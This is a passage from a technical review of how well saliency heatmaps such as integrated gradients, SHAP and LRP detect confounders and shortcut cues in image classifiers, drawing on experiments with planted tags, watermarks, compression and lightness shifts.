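In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied directly to the pessimistic study by Adebayo and colleagues. They applied the scores proposed in that study to artificial heatmaps. Some of these heatmaps were ideal, highlighting a planted stripe for a network that relied on it and the relevant shape for a normal network. Others were pure noise.

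| Heatmaps | Known cue | Unknown cue | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| Pure noise | 0.965 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The scores hardly distinguish a perfect explanation from no explanation. This is surprising, because Adebayo and colleagues had found an SSIM below 0.00023 for two random images. A possible reason is the scale of the maps. SSIM is

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂))

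where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average values of the two maps, σ₁² and σ₂² their variances, σ₁₂ their covariance, and c₁ and c₂ small constants that prevent division by zero. Two unrelated noise maps have a covariance of about zero. If their averages are equal, SSIM is then roughly c₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂). With c₂ = 0.0009, a common setting for values between 0 and 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 gives about 0.005, but the same noise scaled down to a standard deviation of 0.003 gives 0.98. A label such as "weak similarity" therefore means little unless one knows how the researchers scaled the maps.

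Cardozo and colleagues proposed a different test. They trained a second classifier to look at a heatmap and decide whether it came from a reliant or a normal network. The Explainer Divergence Score is this classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 means that the heatmaps contain no usable information about reliance. The score has a basis in information theory. If the second classifier were as good as possible, its average error, measured in bits, would equal

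1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of heatmaps. D is 0 when the sets are indistinguishable and 1 when they never overlap. In practice the classifiers were not good enough for this formula to hold, so the researchers reported accuracy instead.

The cues were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and random noise over the whole image. For each cue, the researchers trained 100 reliant and 100 normal networks to recognise simple computer-generated shapes. They trained the second classifier on the heatmaps of 70 networks of each kind and tested it on those of the remaining 30 of each. The table gives the scores for integrated gradients on two datasets, dSprites and 3dshapes. "Unrelated images" are images without the cue, from classes that never had it in training.

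| Cue | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unrelated images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

On 3dshapes, the second classifier could almost always identify a reliant network from a heatmap of an unrelated image, although the researchers saw nothing in these heatmaps that would let a person do so. It worked even when the cue was noise, which has no specific location in an image. This supplies part of the missing baseline, because the second classifier had to recognise networks it had never seen. Ordinary variation between networks could not have produced such scores, so reliance on the cue, or at least training on images that contained it, left a consistent trace in the heatmaps.

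The paper's subtitle nevertheless goes too far in suggesting that these explanations may be effective for detecting unknown confounders. The second classifier learned from 140 networks that the researchers had already sorted by whether they relied on one particular cue, so someone has to know the cue to create the training set. It would be useful to know whether a classifier trained on squares could recognise networks that rely on stripes, and whether the trace still appears with real photographs and X-rays.

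### A white circle on sunglasses

A 2026 experiment reveals a different way for a heatmap to miss a confounder. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, train a separate network, called an explainer, to produce heatmaps for one particular classifier. The explainer learns by ranking the regions of an image and observing what happens to the classifier's output when they disappear. One of its two goals is to minimise

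deletion score = average class probability as the highest-ranked pixels disappear, step by step

The other is to make the probability rise quickly when the same pixels appear on a blank image. Training takes about four and a half hours on four GPUs, but the trained explainer produces a heatmap in 0.016 seconds.

To test whether their explainer's heatmaps reveal shortcuts, the researchers trained an image classifier further on the same photographs, with a small white circle added to every picture of sunglasses. The altered classifier recognised 100% of the sunglasses pictures that had a circle. The explainer, however, had learned from the original classifier, and its heatmaps highlighted ordinary features of sunglasses but not the circle.

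The researchers then refined the explainer for up to five steps on each test image, using the altered classifier's output. The highlight shifted further towards the circle with each step.

The first heatmaps failed because they described the original classifier instead of the altered one. The explainer makes its map from the image alone, so the altered classifier couldn't affect the map until the explainer was refined. Developers often retrain a model on new data, and an explainer kept from the previous version could continue to produce reassuring heatmaps after the model has picked up a new confounder. Methods such as integrated gradients and SHAP avoid this problem because they run the current model every time. The refined maps are weaker evidence that the method would find an unknown cue, since every test image contained the circle and the researchers knew where to look.

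### Why the verdicts differ

| Test | Did the test images contain the cue? | Did the auditor or the score use knowledge of the cue? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo | Yes | Yes | Most methods highlighted the background |
| Tag, stripe and blur, known-cue score | Yes | Yes | Moderate to high for most tags, mostly weak for blur |
| Tag, stripe and blur, unknown-cue score | No | No | Inconclusive |
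| Tag, lines and block on chest X-rays | Yes | Yes | SHAP and Attri-Net did well, two gradient-based methods did not |
| Square, stripe and noise on simple shapes | Some did | Yes, through 140 sorted networks | A trained classifier did well, but people would see nothing |
| White circle on sunglasses | Yes | Yes | Visible only after refinement |

Nearly all the favourable results come from images that contain the cue. Google PAIR's *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency*, an interactive article from 2022, also tests images without it. It trained classifiers to tell cats from dogs, with a watermark on none, half or all of the cat pictures, and checked how many of the strongest 0.5% of gradient values fell in the watermark's area. When all the training cats had watermarks, most of these values fell there, though the maps were less clear for pictures without one. When half did, the classifier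 mistook many unmarked cats for dogs, but very few of the heatmaps for these errors highlighted the corner where the watermark would have been. The article suggests that heatmaps are poor at showing what is missing, although some of the errors may have had nothing to do with the watermark.

An auditor therefore has to inspect the right images. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) criticises earlier evaluations for mostly ignoring the choice of images, even though it determines how quickly a person finds a defect. The auditor also has to compute the heatmap for the right class. Adebayo and colleagues advise using the class that the cue indicates, on images that contain the cue. An auditor can do this deliberately only with a particular cue in mind.

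Heatmaps are also harder to interpret when the cue is unknown. Confounder sensitivity counts pixels inside a known outline, so it can register a tag that is one bright spot among many. A person without the outline has to decide which bright spot is odd. In one of Google PAIR's examples, the classifier relied on the animal's colour, and the heatmaps highlighted its face and body, which would probably have reassured someone who didn't know about the colour.

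The choice of method matters too, though it's hard to say how much. SHAP's success with tags is a good reason to try it on a finished network, but the 2022 study of tags, stripes and blur did not include it. The studies also used different measures, so we can't tell from the published scores whether SHAP would have done better than SmoothGrad on the tagged hand X-rays.

A recent test on sound recordings comes closer to a search for an unknown cue. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) uses explanations that mark moments in a recording, as a heatmap marks places in an image, and looks for sounds that recur across the marked moments. The researchers planted five cues, and the classifiers learned four of them as shortcuts. The method clearly described three of the four and raised no false alarms. It also detected the fourth, the sound of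 wind, but described it only as a continuous sound.

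## Does a highlighted region prove that the model relies on it?

In the tests with planted cues, many heatmaps highlighted a tag that the network ignored. A heatmap can also make the opposite error and highlight the lungs while the network uses a shortcut. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, defines a faithful heatmap as one that identifies every region with a substantial influence on the output, and no other region. Both errors violate this definition. Nobody can rule them out by eye, because a person can only see whether the highlighted region makes medical sense, and the network doesn't have to use regions that do.

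### Heatmaps of networks that have learned nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two minimum requirements for heatmaps. A heatmap is supposed to explain a particular trained network, so it should change if the network's learned weights are replaced with random numbers. It should also change if the network is trained on shuffled labels. If a heatmap of a CT scan stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it couldn't be explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

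For the weight test, the researchers randomised one block of layers after another, from the output back to the input. They did this to Inception v3, a large network trained on everyday photographs, and to small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. For the label test, they trained small networks on shuffled labels until the networks matched those labels on more than 95% of the training images. The networks could only do this by memorising the images, and on new images they did no better than chance.

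Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Their maps barely changed, however many layers were randomized. Shuffling the labels did change guided backpropagation's maps, but they still covered most of the digit and would have looked plausible to someone who didn't know about the shuffling. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of Inception had been randomized, although the attributions of many of its pixels had changed sign.

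The maps that failed looked very much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. The researchers explain the resemblance using a network with a single layer of small pattern detectors, each of which switches on or off depending on the few pixels it covers. In a uniform area, neighbouring detectors are all in the same state, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, some are on and others off, so the gradient differs from those around it. Edges therefore appear in the map even if the weights are random, and a hospital tag consists almost entirely of sharp edges.

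### The argument over the checks

The developers of integrated gradients objected before the final paper appeared. In *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks…*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced their method's apparent failure to two choices in the analysis in the 2018 preliminary version, which their title names. That version compared maps by Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated, and it dropped the signs of the attributions.

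Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical picture of a handwritten digit are black, so with a black baseline their attributions are zero for both networks. These shared zeros inflate the correlation. Two lists of random positive numbers have a correlation above 0.8 if the same half of their entries are zero. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation between the trained and the randomised network fell to about 0.4. Some correlation remained because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, and the digit is the same in both maps. Multiplying the digit by random numbers gives a correlation of 0.42. When they instead kept the signs of the attributions, the correlation fell to zero.

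Their defence is sound, but it applies only to people who look at signed maps. They acknowledge that they haven't shown such explanations to be trustworthy and that it is unclear how viewers interpret the difference.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object instead to the choice of task. A picture of a digit contains nothing but the digit. A random network may respond to it because it is there, and a trained network should respond to it, so the two maps can be similar even if the method works perfectly. They designed tasks in which the correct maps would differ. In one, they joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one from a particular group of five classes. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. Both it and the input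 gradient passed this test.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) add in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that bad heatmaps can get good scores. The group includes developers of LRP, which scores poorly on the weight test. Two maps of pure noise usually have an SSIM close to zero, the best possible score. Input gradients are noisy, which may partly explain why they do well.

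They also show that a network with random upper layers still has much in common with the original. The lower layers are intact, so any information they filter out still can't affect the output. Strongly active channels also tend to keep their influence. If one such channel contributes positively under random weights, a channel a tenth as active has only about a 3% chance of contributing at least as much. In ResNet-34, randomising a single layer barely changed the heatmap, and the class scores before and after were strongly correlated. This network has skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer. Most of the signal therefore bypassed the random weights, so a faithful heatmap should look much the same.

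Binder and colleagues then ranked the methods by blurring the 30 regions with the highest attributions and measuring how far the output fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP found more influential regions than input gradients or integrated gradients did, which almost reverses the ranking from the weight test. But *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* warns that the results of such tests also depend on the size of the patches, what replaces them, and which class's score the researchers track.

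These results are compatible because a method that is good at finding the object in a photograph, which usually matters to any competent network, can still be bad at showing how two networks differ. Finding a confounder requires the second ability. Guided backpropagation's failure in 2018 is therefore still a reason for caution, especially since the method also had the worst false-alarm scores in the later tests with planted tags.

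Researchers now mostly treat the checks as a minimum. Binder and colleagues recommend using them only to establish whether randomisation has any effect, not to rank methods that pass. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the results also depend on how one draws the random weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the checks necessary but not sufficient, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the weight test only as a complementary diagnostic. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), input gradients and Grad-CAM were again among the methods most sensitive to the weights of convolutional networks, but the paper notes that this sensitivity doesn't make them faithful.

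### One watermark, three kinds of training

A method that passes the checks can distinguish a trained network from a random one. An auditor needs it to distinguish two trained networks, one that uses a tag and one that doesn't. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They placed a translucent white watermark, a logo with some text, over the upper part of some photographs and made three datasets:

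- In the confounded dataset, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark.
- In the balanced dataset, 50% of each had it.
- In the clean dataset, none had it.

For each dataset, they trained 25 convolutional networks, using five ways of dividing the photographs and five random starting points. The table shows the average AUC of each kind of network on test images from all three datasets.

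| Training images | Tested on confounded images | Tested on balanced images | Tested on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| Clean | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The networks trained on confounded images had learned a shortcut, since their AUC fell by 0.13 when the watermark no longer indicated a dog. The balanced networks did equally well whether or not the watermark indicated a dog, so on average it didn't shift their predictions toward either animal.

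The researchers then made two versions of every test photograph, one with the watermark and one without, and computed heatmaps for both. They used integrated gradients, two versions of LRP, deconvolution (a forerunner of guided backpropagation) and Gradient SHAP, which approximates SHAP with gradients and works on pixels instead of patches. For comparison, they also treated the output of an edge detector, and the photograph itself, as if they were heatmaps. Their measure was

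relative importance = average |attribution| of the watermark's pixels / average |attribution| of all pixels

The watermark covers 12% of the photograph, so a value of 2 means it receives 24% of the total attribution. The table gives the averages for cats with the watermark, and those for dogs are slightly lower. The last two columns show how much of the variation in relative importance each factor explains across photographs with and without the watermark.

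| Method | Confounded training | Balanced training | Clean training | Explained by presence of the watermark | Explained by confounded or balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 | 45% | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 64% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 63% | 2% |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 | 67% | 3% |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 | 54% | 3% |
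| Edge detector | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 39% | 0% |
| The photograph itself | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 51% | 0% |

Without the watermark, the same pixels in cat photographs scored between 0.99 and 1.24 for all five methods. The methods therefore highlighted the watermark in every kind of network, including those trained without watermarked images. An auditor who saw it highlighted would learn mainly that the photograph had a watermark. The results were similar when the watermark's position varied between photographs, and when the researchers changed the lightness of whole images instead.

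### Reversing the colours

Clark and colleagues suspected that the methods respond to brightness itself. Software normally stores black as 0 and white as 1, so the researchers reversed these values and trained new networks. The pictures contained the same information, and the new networks learned the task and the shortcut as well as the original ones had.

The heatmaps changed a lot. With Gradient SHAP and the epsilon rule, the watermark now lowered the relative importance of its area instead of raising it. Integrated gradients did the same for the confounded and balanced networks but showed no visible change for the clean ones. Only deconvolution and the alpha-beta rule still highlighted the watermark in all three types of network.

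The formula for integrated gradients explains much of this. With the default baseline of 0, a watermark pixel with a brightness of 0.9 and an average gradient of 0.5 has an attribution of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. In the reversed code, the same pixel has a value of 0.1 and an average gradient of −0.5, so its attribution is only −0.05. The baseline of 0 now represents a white image, and a pale watermark differs little from white. LRP with the epsilon rule behaves similarly because, in many networks, it is equivalent to multiplying the image by its gradient. A developer could therefore make a watermark fade from the heatmap by changing how the software stores the photographs, even though the network would rely on the watermark as much as before.

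### How far the experiment goes

The 2–3% figure understates how informative the heatmaps are, because its calculation includes photographs without a watermark, where there is no mark to highlight. Among cats with the watermark, the alpha-beta averages for confounded and balanced training, 2.11 and 1.77, are about one standard deviation apart, going by the published standard errors. If the values roughly follow a bell curve, a random map from the confounded networks would score higher than one from the balanced networks about 75% of the time. That percentage is optimistic for an auditor with a single network, because the researchers averaged each photograph's score over five networks.

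High attribution in the clean networks isn't necessarily a false alarm either. Their AUC fell from 0.898 on clean images to 0.871 on balanced images and 0.847 on confounded images. The drop between balanced and confounded images suggests that the unfamiliar watermark pushed these networks slightly towards "cat". If so, the watermark influenced their output, and a faithful heatmap should show this. Clark and colleagues ask whether the highlighted pixels carry information about the label, which is a stricter requirement than influencing the prediction.

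The balanced networks are better evidence of false alarms, though they too may have made some use of the watermark. Suppose an X-ray classifier measures the brightness of the lungs, which depends on both disease and exposure, and subtracts the brightness of an empty corner, which depends only on exposure:

score = lung brightness − corner brightness

The corner has no association with the disease, but its gradient is as large as that of the lungs. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor, because it removes unwanted variation from another feature. *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, argues that popular methods give importance to suppressors, so high importance doesn't show that a feature is associated with the label. The balanced networks may similarly have learned to subtract the watermark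 from the fur beneath it. Their heatmaps would then correctly mark the watermark as important, but making the networks ignore it might make them worse.

Several of the researchers' choices limit the result. They took the absolute value of every attribution, although the dispute over the sanity checks had shown that two networks' attributions can differ mostly in sign. A signed map might have shown the watermark as evidence for "dog" in the confounded networks and as mixed evidence in the balanced ones. They tested one kind of network, with only three convolutional layers. They also kept the methods' default settings, arguing that tuning a method requires knowing the correct map, which developers normally don't. The study leaves out Grad-CAM, occlusion, LIME and the patch-based form of SHAP that did well on hospital tags.

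The developers of these methods do not seem to have published a reply, though a 2022 paper by Binder and colleagues contains part of one. They argue that faithful maps of two networks should look alike where the networks' lower layers respond to the same features. That would explain why the heatmaps in Clark's experiment are so similar, but it wouldn't help an auditor who has to tell the networks apart.

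Other researchers still treat a highlighted watermark as proof that the network relies on it. Delzer and Bender, writing two months after Clark and colleagues, say that LRP heatmaps clearly show their network exploiting the watermark on photographs of faces. The network may well have done so, but Clark and colleagues also got heatmaps with bright watermarks from networks that had no such shortcut to learn. The evidence is stronger for the tag on the horse photographs because editing the tag changed the classifier's output.

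### A reassuring map from a poor model

Viviano and colleagues studied the opposite error. They used two chest X-ray tasks to test the common assumption that a network that generalises well will have heatmaps focused on the right anatomy.

In the site task, networks had to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from a Spanish and an American hospital. In training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from the Spanish hospital, and in the test images 90% came from the American one. In the view task, networks had to detect pneumonia in X-rays taken with the beam passing through the patient either from front to back or from back to front. In training, 90% of the pneumonia cases were X-rayed in the same direction, and the test images again reversed the association.

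The researchers compared ordinary training with five methods that use masks to steer a network towards the relevant region. For the site task, the mask was a circle that left out the edges of the X-ray. For the view task, it was a set of boxes that experts had drawn around signs of pneumonia. One method trained the network on copies with the pixels outside the mask shuffled. ActDiff trained it on the full X-ray but penalised differences between its internal features for that image and for the shuffled copy. GradMask and "right for the right reasons" (RRR) penalised large gradients outside the mask. An adversarial method trained a second network to tell the features of full and shuffled images apart, and trained the first to prevent this.

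To score a heatmap, the researchers kept as many of its strongest pixels as the mask contained and computed

overlap = pixels in both the heatmap and the mask / pixels in either

If both contain 1,000 pixels and share 500, the overlap is 500 / 1,500 = 0.33. The table gives averages over ten networks, and the overlap is for integrated gradients. For the networks in the last row, neither the training data nor the test data contained the association.

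| Training | AUC, site task | Overlap, site task | AUC, view task | Overlap, view task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Shuffled copies | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary, no association | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.10 |

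In the view task, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, so it must have removed much of the shortcut, yet the overlap fell from 0.05 to 0.02. The overlap also fell for input gradients and occlusion. GradMask had the best overlap for input gradients, 0.17 compared with 0.10 for ordinary training, but its AUC of 0.49 was no better than guessing.

In the site task, ActDiff's heatmaps overlapped with the mask more than those of the network trained without an association (0.58 against 0.42), but its AUC was lower (0.73 against 0.93). A hospital that chose between these networks by looking at heatmaps would probably pick the worse one, although the AUCs aren't exactly comparable because the two test sets differed.

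Overlap and AUC did rise together in an artificial task, where the network had to count crosses and the confounder was a small mark in a corner. In the view task, the direction of the X-rays changes how the lungs, shoulders and torso look, so a network can use this shortcut while its heatmap highlights the lungs.

These experiments measure agreement with a mask, not faithfulness. A network may use real signs of pneumonia outside the boxes, and a faithful heatmap would then highlight them. The overlaps in the view task are also so small that they may mean little. If the boxes covered a tenth of the image, randomly chosen pixels would have an overlap of about 0.05. Viviano and colleagues add that their datasets were small and the shifts between training and testing large. They claim only that a heatmap in the right place is poor evidence that a network will work elsewhere, not that heatmaps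 and generalisation are never related. A more recent paper on this kind of training has a similar warning as its title, *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026).

### What a second network adds

A single heatmap that highlights a tag gives an auditor a reason to test the tag. It doesn't establish that the network relies on the tag, since the tag's edges and brightness could produce the same heatmap. A heatmap that highlights only the lungs gives the auditor even less information, because the network may be using the wrong property of the lungs or a cue that the method can't show.

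Comparing the network with a second one can remove some of this ambiguity. The auditor trains the same type of network on data where the tag isn't associated with the label, then computes both heatmaps for the same X-ray with the same settings. The tag's edges, its brightness and the baseline are then identical, so they can't by themselves explain a difference between the maps. Chance differences between networks still can, so the auditor needs several networks of each kind.

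The reference networks should have seen the tag in training, equally often in both classes. In Clark's experiment, integrated gradients gave the watermark a relative importance of 1.89 in the confounded networks, which was slightly higher than the 1.72 in the balanced networks, as expected. In the clean networks, it was 2.44. An auditor who used the clean networks as the reference would have found the watermark less important than normal in the confounded networks, and might have cleared them.

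Building a balanced dataset requires knowing what the tag is and which images have it. An auditor who knows this can also add the tag to untagged X-rays and record how the predictions change. This measures reliance directly, without a second network.

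## Why can heatmaps miss a confounder that has no location?

Brightness, scanner noise and file compression affect every pixel. If a network relies on one of them, even an entirely accurate heatmap may show nothing that a person would recognise as a confounder.

### A tag and an average

Suppose an image has 100 pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and four of them form a tag. Model A's score is the mean of the four tag pixels. Model B's score is the mean of all 100 pixels, so it measures overall brightness. In this image the tag is white and every other pixel is 0.5, so A scores 1 and B scores 0.52.

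| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, tag pixel | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Gradient, any other pixel | 0 | 0.01 |
| Gradient × input, tag pixel | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Gradient × input, any other pixel | 0 | 0.005 |
| Gradient × input after scaling, tag pixel | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient × input after scaling, any other pixel | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fall in score when the tag turns black | 1 | 0.04 |

Every method produces a clear result for A. For B, the gradient is the same everywhere. For these simple models, multiplying the gradient by each pixel's value gives the same result as integrated gradients with a black baseline. For B, that result is a copy of the image at a hundredth of its brightness. Scaling then restores the copy to full brightness, so the map highlights whatever is bright in the image, which here is the tag, even though B gives the tag no more weight than any other four pixels.

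Occlusion avoids this mistake, but it produces only small changes in B's score. Blacking out a four-pixel patch can change that score by at most 0.04, while blacking out the tag can change A's by 1. SHAP would match occlusion if hidden patches are black, because the order in which patches are revealed doesn't affect how much each one contributes to a plain average.

These calculations are all correct. B's gradient × input attributions add up to 0.52, exactly its score. But B relies on that total, and the map shows only the individual attributions, after scaling that hides their sum.

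When the confounder is noise, occlusion can even give attributions with the wrong sign. A model might score images by the variance of their pixel values, a crude measure of scanner noise. For an image that is a fine chequerboard of 0.4 and 0.6, the score is 0.01, and the gradient has the same size at every pixel. Covering a two-by-two patch with black raises the score to about 0.019, because the black patch adds contrast. Occlusion would therefore give every patch a negative attribution, as if the noise lowered the score.

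Confounders can escape notice in a heatmap in three ways. A cue spread across the image, like the brightness that B measures, produces a diffuse map. A cue that overlaps the region an expert would examine produces a map that looks correct. A cue that the viewer can't recognise may be clearly highlighted, but the viewer won't know what the highlight means.

### Compression: a cue spread over the whole image

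In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) built a detector to find AI-generated photographs in product reviews on an online marketplace, but file compression misled it. The 169,751 real photographs were WebP files because their hosting service had re-encoded them, while the 16,776 generated images were JPEGs. Both formats usually discard fine detail, but they do so in different ways and leave different traces across the whole image.

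The best network had a PR-AUC (area under the precision-recall curve, a measure suited to rare classes) of 0.9999 on images of products it had not seen in training. Guessing would score about 0.09, the share of generated images in the test set. But the network had mostly learned to distinguish file formats. When the researchers converted the generated test images to WebP as well, its PR-AUC fell to 0.7254. The same conversion changed the scores of five public detectors by at most 0.07, which suggests that it hadn't destroyed the evidence of AI generation.

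The researchers discovered this without a heatmap. They distrusted the near-perfect score, so they changed the format and tested again.

Their first repair, which converted the generated training images to WebP and left the real ones alone, failed. The retrained network scored 0.9976 on converted images but caught only 24.7% of generated images in their original format, apparently because it had learned to detect the conversion. Applying the same final conversion to both classes raised PR-AUC on files in their original formats by 0.176, but 33.0% of images still crossed the decision threshold under at least one of eight compression histories. If the network had relied on a tag, a heatmap could have shown whether it still used the tag after the repair, but compression has no location to check.

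Kuturin and colleagues then compared 17 kinds of map for the repaired detector. Two of the maps ignored the detector and served as controls. The researchers blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and compared the drop in the detector's score with the drop from blurring regions in random order. On 200 photographs in which AI had edited one region, 12 maps did better than random order. On 60 fully generated images, only eight did, and none was a variant of Grad-CAM.

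This difference makes sense if the evidence in a fully generated image is spread over the whole frame, as the researchers believe. But 60 images may have been too few to show a small advantage for the other maps. The comparison also used only blurring. In an earlier test on the network from the first repair, replacing regions with their average colour instead of blurring them reversed the result for one family of methods. These maps explain the repaired detector, so they don't show what a heatmap of the original network would have looked like.

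### Colour: a cue inside the right object

A well-known artificial dataset of coloured handwritten digits shows how an overlapping cue can produce a reassuring heatmap. Each digit has its own colour in the training images, but the colours are shuffled or reversed in the test images. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) reports that a simple network got 100% of the training images right but only 23% of the test images, where guessing would give about 10%.

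In one example, the network mistook a zero for a nine. The zero had the colour of the nines in the training set, and the Grad-CAM map highlighted the zero. The highlight was correct because the network was using the digit's pixels, but for their colour instead of their shape. Colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so the highlight's location could not show which one the network was using.

The same problem arises in more complex scenes. Stammer and colleagues describe a task in which a picture belongs to a class if it contains a large cube and a large cylinder, but every large cube in the training images is grey. A heatmap would highlight the cube whether the network had learned "large cube" or "large grey cube".

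One solution is a network that first describes every object by its shape, size, colour and material, and then classifies the scene from these descriptions. Integrated gradients can then compute a separate attribution for "grey". This works only if the description includes the confounder. For chest X-rays, someone would have to decide in advance to include exposure or scanner noise.

### Cues that are hard to see

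A confounder can have a clear location and still be hard to recognise, as with the blurred backgrounds in the earlier planted-cue tests. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, varied the visibility of a cue while keeping its location the same. They took photographs of similar bird species and assigned the labels at random, so the birds themselves could not be used to predict the labels. Then they altered only the photographs with a positive label. Any network with accuracy well above 50% had to be using the alteration.

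This design avoids a weakness in the 2020 test with birds on sky and dogs on bamboo. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on that dataset and found that it could also do well from the animals alone, so it wasn't necessarily relying only on the background.

They used five cues, all confined to part of the image:

| Cue | Where it was | What made it more visible |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | Outside a central circle | Stronger blur |
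| Dimming | Inside a central circle | Darker centre |
| Colour shift | A vertical stripe | Larger shift |
| Noise | A vertical stripe | More random pixels, from 2% to 10% |
| Watermark | Somewhere within a rectangle | Larger text, from 7 to 15 pixels |

For each heatmap, the researchers calculated

attribution share = total |attribution| inside the cue's region / total |attribution| in the image

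The region covered everywhere the cue could appear, because a network can also use the cue's absence. If a network relies only on the cue, the share should be close to 100%.

In their main test, the researchers computed heatmaps for the 70% of networks that reached an accuracy above 95%. They tried input gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP. SHAP did best, with an average share of 69% for regions that covered 40% of the image on average, so a random map would have scored 40%. No method came consistently close to 100%, and the maps often detected a watermark better when it was present than when the network was using its absence.

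The visibility test used 20 groups of five networks, and only the strength of the cue differed within a group. SHAP gave watermarks a larger share as the text grew, but no other combination of method and cue showed a consistent trend. A perfect method would also show no trend, since it would give the cue 100% at every level, but these shares were generally too low for an auditor to count on any of the methods to find a faint cue. Zhou and colleagues point out that people most need help finding faint cues.

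They recommend that developers first test a heatmap method on networks they have forced to use a known cue. This test works only for cues with a location. If the researchers had dimmed the whole photograph, the cue's region would have been the whole image, and every map, even a random one, would have scored 100%.

### Changing the lightness of whole images

Clark and colleagues altered whole images in a companion to their watermark experiment. They used 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, and described each pixel by hue, lightness and saturation instead of red, green and blue. They first gave every photograph the same spread of lightness values, with an average of 0.5. They then shifted the average to 0.33 to darken a photograph or to 0.67 to lighten it.

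In the confounded dataset, half of the animals were darker and half of the vehicles lighter. In the balanced dataset, a quarter of each class was darker and a quarter lighter. The baseline dataset had no brightness changes. The table gives the average AUC of networks trained on each dataset.

| Training images | Tested on confounded images | Tested on balanced images | Tested on baseline images |
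|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.968 | 0.643 | 0.870 |
| Balanced | 0.892 | 0.891 | 0.896 |
| Baseline | 0.875 | 0.877 | 0.898 |

When lightness no longer indicated the class, the AUC of the confounded networks fell from 0.97 to 0.64. This is a much larger drop than the watermark had caused, so these networks clearly relied on lightness.

Since lightness has no location, the researchers measured attribution by colour channel instead of position:

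relative importance of lightness = total |attribution| of lightness / average of the totals for hue, lightness and saturation

Each total covers the whole image. A value of 1 means lightness receives a third of the attribution, and 3 means it receives all of it. If the methods reflected what the networks had learned, the confounded networks should have had clearly higher values than the others.

Instead, the attribution values mostly depended on the test image. Integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP and both versions of LRP gave lightness more attribution in lightened photographs and less in darkened ones, whichever dataset the network had learned from. A network that had learned to associate darkness with "animal" should have used darkness as evidence too, but these methods gave lightness the least importance in dark photographs.

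Multiplying the gradient by the input can produce this pattern even if the network doesn't change. Suppose the gradient for lightness is 1 at every pixel, and hue and saturation together contribute 0.5 per pixel. If average lightness is 0.33, 0.5 or 0.67, the relative importance of lightness is 1.2, 1.5 or 1.7, respectively.

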